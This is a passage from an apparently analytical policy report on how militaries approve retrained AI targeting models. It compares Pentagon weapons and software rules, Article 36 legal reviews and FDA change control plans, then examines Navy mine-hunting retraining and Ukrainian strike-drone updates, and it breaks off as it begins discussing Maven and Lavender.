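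A yearly review would be a large change for a policy that went more than ten years between its first two versions. It would not help much with individual updates, because a model retrained weekly would go through about 52 versions between reviews. Clearer definitions would help more. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, and it would be good to add a definition of "system algorithms".

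Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried by the revision because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He also said the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was less confident and wrote to Hegseth to ask what was going into the revision. He had received no reply when NOTUS published its article.

Congress has considered putting the rules into law so that a new directive or the Barrier Removal Board could not remove them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would write the existing review process into law. It would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures and near misses. Both would be useful for retraining,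 since each recorded failure could become a case in the next regression test. The draft would require DOT&E to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A separate Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would require DOT&E to publish test standards for the AI components of autonomous weapons, with benchmarks for reliability and robustness.

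Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September may indicate how the department would treat updates. Many counter-drone weapons that protect bases are exempt from the senior review, so safety and legal reviews matter more for them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a weapons safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the official release, adds that the earlier review must have covered the same "system, configuration and use case". If new weights make a new configuration, the services may review the weapon again. If the configuration is unchanged, somebody must decide whether the retraining created a new risk, which is difficult without testing the model.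 Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

### When lawyers must look again

Weapons that skip the senior review still need a legal one. Directive 3000.09 calls for legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't limit these reviews to substantial modifications, so read literally, it requires one for every retrained version. The Army's own rule requires a review only after a substantial change.

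Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, raises the same problem for the states that have joined it. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define "new". The Red Cross guide extends it to modified weapons, which would include a weapon with a new warhead but not obviously one with new model weights.

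There is a good argument for reviewing every version, because a lawyer who knows only that developers added tank images cannot tell whether the weapon has become more likely to attack tractors. The argument against is mostly practical. The counter-drone memorandum sets a target of 10 days for legal reviews, so with weekly updates a second review would begin before the first ended. Troops would meanwhile keep using the old version, which may mistake more tractors for tanks than the new one. Defenders of the looser rule can also argue that the lawyer judges a weapon's design, intended use and expected effects, and that a routine update is not meant to change any of them.

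It would be better for the lawyer to state the facts on which the opinion depends, such as a maximum rate of attacks on protected vehicles, and for testers to check them on each version. The opinion would stand until a version failed. This moves most of the work to the testers, and the opinion is only as reliable as their data.

### Britain, China and Russia

The United Kingdom has joined the protocol and conducts Article 36 reviews. It also has general rules for military AI in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Unlike Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 applies to AI across the department, not only to weapons, so it covers software that nominates targets for an analyst. Its requirements apply throughout a system's life, and it makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations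 use AI. This approach suits retraining better than a rule that depends on who selects the target, because semi-autonomous weapons and analysts' tools can lose abilities in an update just as autonomous weapons can.

China and Russia have also joined the protocol, so Article 36 binds them, but neither is known to have published rules on approving retrained targeting models. In a 2018 position paper for United Nations talks, China listed five characteristics of the autonomous weapons that concerned it, including an ability to learn from the environment and expand their functions beyond what humans expect. Ordinary retraining, in which developers choose the data and release a new version, would not meet that description. Russia has argued in the same talks that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a new treaty, which leaves any checks on its updated models to internal procedures that outsiders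 cannot see.

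## Approving the update process instead of each update: military software and medical devices

Officials who approve an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 could approve its later updates at the same time, but the directive contains no instructions for doing so. The Pentagon already lets some teams update software on military networks without asking for permission each time, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets some manufacturers retrain the models in medical devices under a plan it has approved in advance. In both cases a person takes responsibility for a procedure, and updates that follow it go out without a new decision. The FDA's arrangement is the closer precedent for a tank detector because it concerns whether the device still works, while the Pentagon's concerns security.

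### The ordinary authority to operate

To get an authority to operate, a programme goes through the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's standard process for security risk. The team rates how much damage a breach could do, chooses protections to match, puts them in place and documents them. Assessors check the protections, and an authorising official decides whether to accept the risk that remains. A 2025 guide from the Department of Defense adapts the process to AI systems, from purchase to disposal, but it is still about cybersecurity.

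A single authorization can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. That pace suits systems that rarely change, but a detector retrained weekly would go through 52 to 78 versions in that time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said the process can take up to two years, so software and AI models may be out of date before troops get them.

*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the source of Stanley's remarks, also reports that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents to automate parts of the process. Stanley said that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now require people to type "massive pages of documents". The agents could save a lot of writing, but they would not shorten the time assessors need to check whether the protections exist. They might lengthen it if a fluent document described a protection that nobody had installed. Edwards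 gives no results from the pilot.

### Continuous authorization

Under continuous authorization, an official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release updates without separate approval for each. A Pentagon memorandum of February 2022 sets three conditions. Officials must be able to monitor the system's security controls continuously, the team must be able to respond to attacks in real time, and developers must use an approved design for their pipeline, the chain of automated steps that builds, tests and releases each version. The authorizing official can withdraw the authorization if they no longer accept the risk.

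Congress has since written continuous authorization into law, along with reciprocity, under which one service accepts another's authorization. War on the Rocks calls reciprocity "largely aspirational".

The most recent rules on evidence are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), also known as Instruction 8430.01, which took effect on 8 September. Pipelines must produce evidence that other computers can read, including:

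- a software bill of materials, which lists every component so that engineers can find the programs that contain a newly discovered flaw
- a record of where the software came from and how the pipeline built it
- the results of security scans
- data on how well the software is running in operation.

Teams must also produce results from code analysis, staged attacks and fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program malformed inputs to see whether it breaks. Cyber Command specifies the logs and automated evidence that pipelines must supply for monitoring. The pipeline itself needs authorization and protection, because an attacker who controlled it could put anything into the next update. Government teams must still run independent cyber tests from time to time, because automated evidence alone is not enough.

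Almost none of this evidence shows whether a model can recognise a tank. A retrained detector that misses every tank would still pass every security check if its components had no known flaws, its build record matched the file of weights, the scans found nothing and the program ran at its usual speed. The build record would not reveal poisoned training data either, since it would accurately identify the training run that produced the bad model.

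Continuous authorization is still useful for a targeting model because it removes one long wait, the separate security approval for each update. Pipelines like those used for the US Navy's mine-hunting drones can run accuracy tests alongside the security scans.

### AI-written code and the benchmark rule

Instruction 8430.01 lets developers use AI to write software but treats that code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function that is critical to security or safety. AI-written tests need the same or similar scrutiny as human-written ones. This matters for regression testing, because a badly written test may pass every version. Developers stay fully accountable for AI-written code, and Harper (2026) infers in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that personnel could be blamed if things go badly.

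Another clause goes beyond security and requires the services to define measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring the benchmarks in operation. This covers vehicle detectors, so someone has to measure whether they find vehicles. The clause does not specify who does this or whose images they use, so a service could satisfy it with the developer's own images. It also does not make clear whether each update counts as a new deployment.

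The instruction refers testers to the Pentagon's manuals on testing software and cyber defences. It does not cite Manual 5000.101, which still applies to operational tests. A software team that worked only from the instruction would therefore not learn about the independent test dataset.

Under the instruction, DOT&E must also require operational testers to accept validated automated results as evidence if the results have "sufficient operational fidelity". A pipeline's regression results could therefore count towards an operational evaluation, but the testers would have to judge whether the pipeline's images were recent enough.

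### Whether new weights need a person's approval

The Department of War defines software as programs made up of instructions, rules, routines or statements, together with recorded material, such as algorithms and formulas, that would enable someone to produce the program. A file of weights contains only numbers, but it could still count as "related material" because the detector cannot work without it. Whether weights count as software hardly matters for the rules on evidence, since the detector as a whole is software and new weights come in the same package.

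The rule on human approval covers "AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality". Retraining can change whether a detector marks an ambulance as a target, which is surely safety-critical, and training software makes the change without a person choosing any of the new parameter values. Read literally, the rule therefore requires a person to approve each retrained version.

The narrower reading is more natural. The rule appears in a part of the instruction about using AI to develop software, the sentences around it concern code, and it was probably written with programming assistants in mind. Developers who retrain a detector choose the data and settings and then run an optimisation procedure, and few would call the result AI-generated. The case for human approval would be stronger if an AI agent had chosen the images, started the training and picked the best candidate.

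Even under the wider reading, a reviewer could not read weights the way programmers read code. The reviewer would have to rely on test results, so the approval would be only as reliable as the tests.

The same ambiguity affects record-keeping. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Pentagon playbook, refers to a draft of the instruction that introduced an "AI Bill of Materials", which covered AI models and training data. The final text requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that teams "used to generate or test software". That wording fits a coding assistant better than it fits a detector's own training images. A full record would help testers check whether any of their held-out images were included in the training data.

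The instruction does not apply to prototypes funded from the Pentagon's research budgets until they move into acquisition or operational use. Naming model weights in the definitions would settle most of these questions.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA has had to deal more directly with models that change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency's traditional review looks at a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally had to apply again to make a significant change. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress put it into law in December 2022.

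A manufacturer can describe future changes to a medical device when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA approves this plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. An early example is Caption Guidance, software that coaches users through taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its maker had included a plan for later modifications.

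The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) gives advice on writing a plan, which has three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether updates will be installed automatically or manually, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA advises manufacturers to limit the number of changes and make each one specific enough to test.

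The modification protocol covers the data, retraining, tests and release. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This guards against bio-creep, in which small losses in performance add up over successive versions. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

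As an exception to this last rule, a manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when a scanner was faulty, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to look for such a cause, and every repeat is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck.

**The impact assessment** compares the benefits and risks of the device with each change to those of the unmodified device. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

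The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. Its plan requires a statistically significant drop in false alarms, and the new version's recall (the share of real emergencies it catches) must not fall below the original's by more than a set non-inferiority margin. A version that meets both criteria can go to hospitals without another application.

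### When a manufacturer has to apply again

Every change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on more data from the same kinds of patient and signal easily meets this requirement. The plan may also cover a new make of scanner, or a group of patients within the population the FDA has already approved. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change to the plan itself generally needs one too.

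The agency's other invented examples show how narrow a plan is:

| Change after approval | New application? |
|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard | No |
| The same software uses images from a thermal camera, which the plan does not mention | Yes |
| The manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned, but establishes the correct answers by a different method | Yes |
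| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays also learns to detect collapsed lungs, with equal accuracy | Yes |

The ventilator example is the most relevant to targeting models. The plan included the change and the retraining went ahead, but the manufacturer could not label its data by the method it had promised. A military unit could easily face the same problem if the plan called for soldiers to inspect vehicles on the ground and fighting forced the unit to rely on a second drone instead.

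The FDA's guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow an approved plan. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the agency can seize it or seek an injunction. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 version of the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties.

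Some manufacturers win approval by showing that their device is equivalent to a competitor's device already on sale. They have to compare it with a version that the FDA has cleared, not one that includes later, unreviewed changes.

There is little public evidence about how well updates under these plans have worked. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter in which Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use the plans. They called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance. Low use could mean that a good plan is hard to write or that few manufacturers retrain often enough to need one, but it does not show whether the plans stop bad updates.

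Evidence is lacking partly because manufacturers keep the test results in their own records. The FDA does not intend to reassess past changes that followed the plan when a manufacturer applies for something else. The plans are carefully designed to approve updates in advance, but their safety record is mostly unknown.

### Differences between a hospital and a battlefield

Hospitals often find out whether a device was right, because doctors examine the patient and see what happens next. Even so, the FDA asks manufacturers what they will do when the clinicians' agreed answer is wrong, and whether the device tends to make the same mistakes. A drone crew may never learn what it hit under a camouflage net, and the tanks that a detector misses leave no record. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor devices after each update and catch problems that the tests missed, but a military force would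 catch far fewer of these problems.

Patients also do not disguise an illness to defeat the software. The FDA asks how manufacturers will keep their data up to date as scanners, treatments and patient populations change, and how they will prevent malicious additions or deletions. It does not have to consider an opponent who studies each update to find something the new version cannot detect. Continuous authorization requires live monitoring because it assumes an active enemy, but that enemy is a hacker on the network rather than an opponent using new camouflage.

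The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, and some of its scrutiny is public. It recommends that public summaries of a device describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance an update must reach. A military plan would be at least partly secret, since an opponent could use a list of the camouflage the model handles. Military authorising officials work for the same department as the programmes they assess.

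The military could, however, be stricter than the FDA by keeping the evidence out of the developer's control. Medical manufacturers test their own updates, but government testers could hold the test images for a targeting model, as Manual 5000.101 envisages.

Bad updates are also harder to withdraw in a war zone than in a hospital. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, and a hospital can switch off a monitor and have a nurse watch the patient. The instruction on military software lists rollback among the features that teams must test, but a unit whose radio links are jammed may keep flying a version that headquarters has withdrawn. The older version may also be useless if the update was a response to new enemy camouflage.

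### A change plan for a tank detector

A plan for a retrained targeting model could follow the FDA's outline, with an automated pass rule as its acceptance criteria. For the invented drone that searches farmland and attacks one model of tank, it would need at least these entries:

| Part of the plan | What it would specify |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Retraining on new images of the approved tank, including improvised camouflage, from approved sensors over farmland, up to once a week |
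| Changes not covered | New target types, sensors or regions, and any lowering of the confidence threshold |
| Labels | How soldiers establish what each image shows, from how many separate sites, and what they may do if the usual method is impossible |
| Test data | The share of new images that goes to government testers, and how often they replace old ones |
| Acceptance criteria | The largest acceptable loss on each slice, against both the original and the current version, and a fixed limit on marking protected vehicles as targets |
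| Version tested | The compressed model that runs on the drone |
| Impact assessment | The effect on crews who have learned the old version's habits, and on the facts behind the legal opinion |
| Release | What crews learn about the conditions in which the new version is worse |
| Withdrawal | Who can order a return to an earlier version, and how the order reaches every drone |
| Expiry | A date, a number of updates or an enemy action that ends the plan |

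The confidence threshold belongs in the update plan because lowering it makes the drone attack more objects without any retraining. An expiry date matters more for this plan than for a medical device's, since an opponent can make the plan's assumptions false at any time.

The acceptance criteria are the hardest part to write in advance. The hypothetical update at the start of this account raised recall on tyre-covered tanks from 20% to 90% but lowered it on bare tanks from 93% to 80%. It would fail under a plan that allowed recall on bare tanks to fall by at most 3 percentage points, even if almost every tank at the front were now covered in tyres.

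The plan could instead tie the permitted loss to the enemy's behaviour. If a share w of the enemy's tanks wear tyres, the new version finds more tanks overall when

0.70 × w > 0.133 × (1 − w), so w > 0.16

On these figures, the update is worth having once about one tank in six is covered. But the test set had only 30 bare tanks and 20 covered ones. If the new version still finds the four covered tanks that the old one found, the pessimistic estimates, from the same lower-bound formula as before, are a gain of 53 points on covered tanks and a loss of 26 points on bare ones. The break-even share of covered tanks then rises to about one in three. A cautious plan might allow a loss that large only when reconnaissance shows that at least a third of the tanks are covered. False alarms would need a separate limit.

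Software could apply that rule in seconds, but analysts would have to estimate the share w from recent sightings. They could not safely use the detector's own output, because the old version misses most of the covered tanks. The plan would have to name the person who certifies the estimate. That person would not be approving the model, but their certification could determine whether the update goes into service.

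Whoever signs the plan accepts responsibility for versions that do not exist yet. The FDA limits that risk by keeping plans narrow and requiring manufacturers to retain the evidence they would otherwise have submitted. With little extra effort, a military could also have the pipeline send every release's test results to the official who signed the plan, and have government testers rerun a random sample of the tests on images the pipeline had never used.

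## Retesting in days: US Navy mine-hunting drones and Ukrainian strike drones

The US Navy already updates some of its models about as fast as such a change plan would allow. Its Project AMMO retrains the models that detect mines in sonar and camera data from underwater drones, and has cut update time from months to days. In Ukraine, companies and units update the models on strike drones during the war, and front-line crews do much of the testing. Officials in both countries have published far more about speed and hits than about errors.

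### How Project AMMO updates a model

An underwater drone searches the seabed with cameras and side-scan sonar, which builds a picture from echoes. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that sailors used to go through the images to tell fish traps from explosives, but models on board the drones now do most of this sorting.

The models need retraining because seabeds differ and opponents change their mines. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, which set up the project with the Navy, told Bloomberg that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. The Navy SBIR research call *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* acknowledges that marine life and clutter degrade target recognition in coastal waters, because developers built the current models for uniform seabeds. In an example from outside mine hunting, the University of Delaware reports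 that a model that was good at finding scallops off the Delaware coast "failed spectacularly" farther north.

Doug Beck, then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, described the old process for updating the Lionfish underwater drone (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). Operators took the software out of the vehicle and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later.

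In 2022 the unit chose five companies to build a faster process for updating the models. These companies supply the tools, while Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory develop the models, according to ExecutiveBiz. An update goes through seven steps.

1. **Data recovery.** The team copies sonar and camera data from the drones to a secure government cloud.
2. **Labelling.** People mark what the images show. Captain Jon Haase, the Navy programme manager, said in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* that developers need stored, labelled data, and that learning from a single example "is not the world we live in at the moment". A tool from Arize AI groups similar images, which helps developers notice a new type of object, but somebody still has to find out whether it is a mine.
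3. **Retraining.** Developers fit the model again on the enlarged data. Software from Weights & Biases (2024) records the versions of the data and of the models.
4. **Comparison of versions.** With those records, developers can run the old and new models on the same images. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* states that the pipeline allows the Pentagon to have models "validated and redeployed quickly", but does not explain who validates them or against what.
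5. **Compression.** Latent AI's software shrinks the model to fit the drone's small computer. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* promises "minimal accuracy loss" without a figure. The Pentagon's test manual asks testers to consider this effect, so they need results for the compressed version.
6. **Deployment.** The Navy sends the model to the drones by remote link when they surface. Haase expects to need a whole fleet of models, with a register of which one suits which waters. Loading the wrong one could do as much harm as a bad retraining.
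7. **Monitoring.** Fiddler AI's software looks for data drift. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* describes it as a way to find the root cause of a problem and speed up the next retraining.

Like other label-free methods, monitoring does not reveal how many mines a model is missing. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* explains that the company's software tracks differences between new images and the training images and raises alerts, which can prompt a check. In one of the company's illustrations, the software explains why a model mistook sonar images of planes for ships, but it could do so only because somebody already knew the images showed planes.

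### Reported times and the 2023 exercise

In autumn 2023 the Navy tested the pipeline in an exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. According to Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the Navy office responsible, the team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives the official result, a 97% cut in update time.

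Domino Data Lab, whose platform connects the other four companies' tools, has published two different figures for the same work. Its June 2024 announcement reported two weeks (Domino Data Lab, 2024), and its later case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, reports six days.

| Account | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Daily, official account of the 2023 exercise | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
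| Bloomberg, quoting a Defense Innovation Unit officer | Deploying a model to the drones | 6 months | Under a week |
| Taylor, quoting Beck | Updating a drone's software | 6 months | 1–2 weeks, and 6 days in an exercise with Australia |
| Domino Data Lab, vendor, June 2024 | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, vendor, June 2024 | Deploying | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, vendor, later case study | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
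| Domino Data Lab, vendor, later case study | Deploying | 6 months | 6 days |

Cutting six months to six days is a reduction of about 97%, so the official percentage fits the shortest times. Latent AI claims both a 97% cut and an 18-fold reduction, but the latter would leave about ten days. Beck's account probably explains most of the disagreement. The normal time seems to have been one to two weeks, with six days the best result in an exercise.

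The Navy could have sped up its updates without cutting any tests. Much of the old delay came from mailing software back and forth and from waiting for the vehicles, because the Navy updated their software only during hardware maintenance. The published figures don't separate testing from the other steps, so it is unclear whether testing took an afternoon or most of the six days.

### The 2026 contract and Iranian mines

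The project became urgent in spring 2026. After a war of several weeks between the United States and Iran, President Trump said the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil shipments. The Reuters report *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) linked a new contract worth up to $99.7 million to the mine clearing and to Project AMMO.

The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) lists a $16,596,632 award to Domino Data Lab for "machine learning", with four one-year options that would bring the total to an estimated $99,745,337. The Navy has therefore committed to about a sixth of that total. The notice does not confirm the contract's link to mine hunting. It doesn't mention AMMO, mines or the strait, and it describes software to improve systems "throughout the Department of War". A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment for Reuters.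 Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) calls the contract a follow-on to AMMO, but says it is meant to expand the technology beyond mine hunting. That expansion had begun a year earlier with a $16.5 million award, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that if drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to move to Hormuz, the Navy "could be ready in a week rather than a year". That hypothetical timeline depends on having labelled sonar images of Iranian mines, which retraining software cannot supply. The Navy would need images of mines it had already found or of copies it had laid itself.

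### Speed without a published accuracy

Verdict (2024) reports that the Navy turned to the Defense Innovation Unit because it was concerned that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. The results that officials and companies have published since then are about speed, and do not include any model's precision or recall before or after an update.

The closest thing to an operational result comes from Campbell, who told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed. Missions had become two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. Those are real benefits, but the model could still miss more mines than the sailors did, since flagging fewer objects also makes the search faster.

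Weights & Biases and Fiddler AI both report passing three phases of government acceptance testing, which covered whether the software worked, its security and the automation of deployment. These tests were of the companies' tools, so passing them does not show that a model delivered by those tools can recognise a mine.

Commodore Shaun Lieb, who commanded the Navy task force involved, came closest to vouching for the models when he said that his force could update them quickly "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance". He gave no numbers and did not claim to have approved any version. Officials have not said publicly who accepted each new model, which images that person relied on or how much loss of performance they would have tolerated. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 does not apply, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms.

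The Navy has good reason to keep some of this secret, because anyone laying mines would like to know which types the drones miss. It presumably has its own figures, since Stone reports that the software lets it monitor the models' performance in the field and identify failures. The Navy could still disclose who approves updates and whether government testers hold images that the developers never see, without revealing a detection rate.

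The Navy's incentives also favour speed. According to Domino, under the data and AI strategy it adopted in July 2026, the Navy measures success by "Mean Time to Effect", the time from raw sensor data to a result in operations. A team can improve that number by testing less. Also recording the mines that each version missed would help show any harm from reduced testing.

### How Ukraine updates its strike drones

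Machine vision on most Ukrainian strike drones tracks a target that a pilot has already chosen. The pilot steers the small drone by its video feed, which Russian jamming often cuts before impact. Software on the drone then keeps the target in view and steers the last stretch by itself. A smaller group of drones can also recognise targets. When Ukraine's defence ministry approved the Saker Scout drone in 2023, it said the drone could identify enemy equipment, even under camouflage, and record its position.

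Ukraine has plenty of data for retraining. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a non-profit system that collects video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews, had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister, said Ukraine would also let its allies train models on its combat data.

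Footage still needs labels, and it doesn't represent the battlefield fairly. Crews film where they expect to find the enemy, so farms and ordinary traffic are probably under-represented. Developers who treat every filmed strike as an example of a valid target would copy the crews' mistakes into the next version. If a pilot mistook a tractor for a tank and nobody corrected the record, the training data would include an image of a tractor labelled "tank".

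Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets, according to Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who studied the country's military AI in 2025. These models run on a drone's cheap computer and are quick to retrain. But they learn from less varied data, so it is more important to test them on unfamiliar scenes.

### Official approval and front-line testing

Ukraine has a formal approval step, in which the defence ministry "codifies" a drone or guidance module as a product. This gives it an entry and a stock number in the military supply catalogue, which makes it easier for the state to buy. The ministry's announcements typically describe what the product can do but do not give error rates for its software. They also do not make clear whether a manufacturer has to return for approval after retraining the model. If it does not, the first approval covers later versions in practice, without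 the acceptance criteria that the FDA would require for a medical device.

Much of the evidence about whether a version works therefore comes from the units that fly it. In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology organisation, invited foreign companies to send weapons for trial at the front. The companies would train the users online, and Ukrainian forces would try out the products and send back reports. These testers are independent of the developer and know the conditions, two things an operational test is meant to provide. But they are also fighting, and they have little time to compare a new version with the old one under the same conditions.

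The state also collects evidence of strikes through a points scheme, in which units submit video of their hits and earn points to spend on more drones. Units therefore have a strong reason to film successes carefully, but no similar reason to document a miss or a vehicle that turned out to be civilian.

### What the hit rates measure

Two sets of figures for Ukrainian drones circulate widely. Max Makarchuk, who led Brave1's work on AI, told Reuters in 2024 that most units flying small strike drones hit their target 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. He predicted that AI-guided drones would hit about 80% of the time. Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful engagements from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

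Makarchuk and Bondar agree on the hit rate with AI guidance but not on the rate without it. AI guidance roughly doubles the hit rate for most units on Makarchuk's figures and multiplies it by about five on Bondar's. Makarchuk's figure for the rate with AI guidance was a forecast. Neither gives the number of flights or says how drones brought down by jamming on the way were counted.

Both figures also measure only whether a drone reaches its target, not whether the target was what the crew believed. A drone that flies accurately into a misidentified tractor counts as a hit until somebody corrects the identification. The pilot is responsible for that error if the drone only follows an object the pilot chose. But if the drone recognises targets itself, misidentification is the most important error legally, and the hit rate leaves it out.

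Ukraine's defence ministry has also said that its Avengers system, which analyses video from drones and fixed cameras, spots 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Precision and recall can't be calculated from this figure without knowing how many of the detections were correct and how many vehicles the system missed. The count would also rise if a new version wrongly identified more tractors as military equipment.

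### What combat reveals that a test set does not

Combat exposes a model to the enemy's current camouflage, jamming and decoys, along with smoke, dirty lenses and tired crews. Testers who build a held-out test set have to guess at these conditions or wait for pictures. Combat also tests the whole drone, so it can reveal faults such as a guidance module that works well until the motors shake the camera.

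A unit can detect a very bad update quickly. Suppose the old version hits 50% of the time and the new one 10%. About 20 flights with each would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the new version hits 40% of the time, the unit needs about 390 flights with each for the same chance, and its flights with the new version would score about 39 fewer hits than the same number with the old one.

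Comparing the old and new versions is only fair if conditions stay the same. If a unit flies the old version in May and the new one in June, a change in Russian jamming may explain the difference in results. With some discipline and no special equipment, the unit could avoid this by randomly loading the two versions onto drones from the same batch and recording every flight, including the failures.

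### Errors that nobody reports

Strike drones destroy much of the evidence of how their targeting software performed. The software takes over when the video link fails, so the pilot often cannot see its mistakes as they happen. A second drone may film the strike, but smoke and distance can hide what the first one hit. If the target was a civilian car, the people most likely to know may be dead, or on the other side of the front line and unable to report it.

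Objects that the model overlooks are even harder to check. Suppose an underwater drone's new model has dismissed 20,000 images as harmless, and six of them show mines. If sailors recheck 500 of those images at random, they have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Rechecking all 20,000 would use up the time that the model was meant to save. The Navy may eventually find a missed mine in another search, or a ship may hit it.

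As with tyres on their own tanks, testers can stage this case by laying dummy mines in known positions and counting how many the drone finds. Even if it found all 40 dummies, it could still miss about 7% of such mines, by the calculation used earlier for ambulances. But testers can repeat the trial for every new version, and it measures missed mines, which ordinary operations don't reveal. A force could run a similar trial on land by putting tractors and civilian vans among the targets on a range.

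### Who pays for a bad update

If a new mine-detection model misses mines, it endangers the crews who sail through the cleared channel, many of whom would be merchant sailors with no say in accepting the model. False alarms can keep a strait closed for longer, because divers or other drones have to inspect each fish trap the model mistakes for a mine. The sailors who run the search would soon complain about false alarms, but missed mines would go unreported until one exploded.

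When a retrained model loses its target, Ukrainian crews waste drones and leave the infantry they support exposed, so they have strong reason to report the problem and go back to the old version or switch suppliers. This check is faster than most test offices could provide. It works poorly when a drone hits the wrong target, because the civilians or friendly soldiers it hits have no channel to the developer. A company that learns only from its users will probably fix lost targets before wrong ones.

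## Human checks on Maven and Lavender

Officials have published no error rates for the Navy's mine-detection models or Ukraine's strike drones, so outsiders cannot compare them with the people whose work they took over. Journalists have reported error rates for two other targeting systems, Maven and Lavender. The US armed forces use Maven to find objects in imagery. The Israeli military reportedly used Lavender in Gaza to rate residents by how likely they were to be militants. People checked the output of both systems, and the journalists' accounts are detailed enough to judge how useful those checks were.

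### Maven's score against the analysts'

The Maven Smart System puts satellite pictures, drone video and other data on one map. It outlines possible targets in yellow and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue, and people decide what to do about the targets. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began trying it out for targeting in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a drill that summer in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm the target. After they confirmed it, the software sent a message to a rocket launcher.

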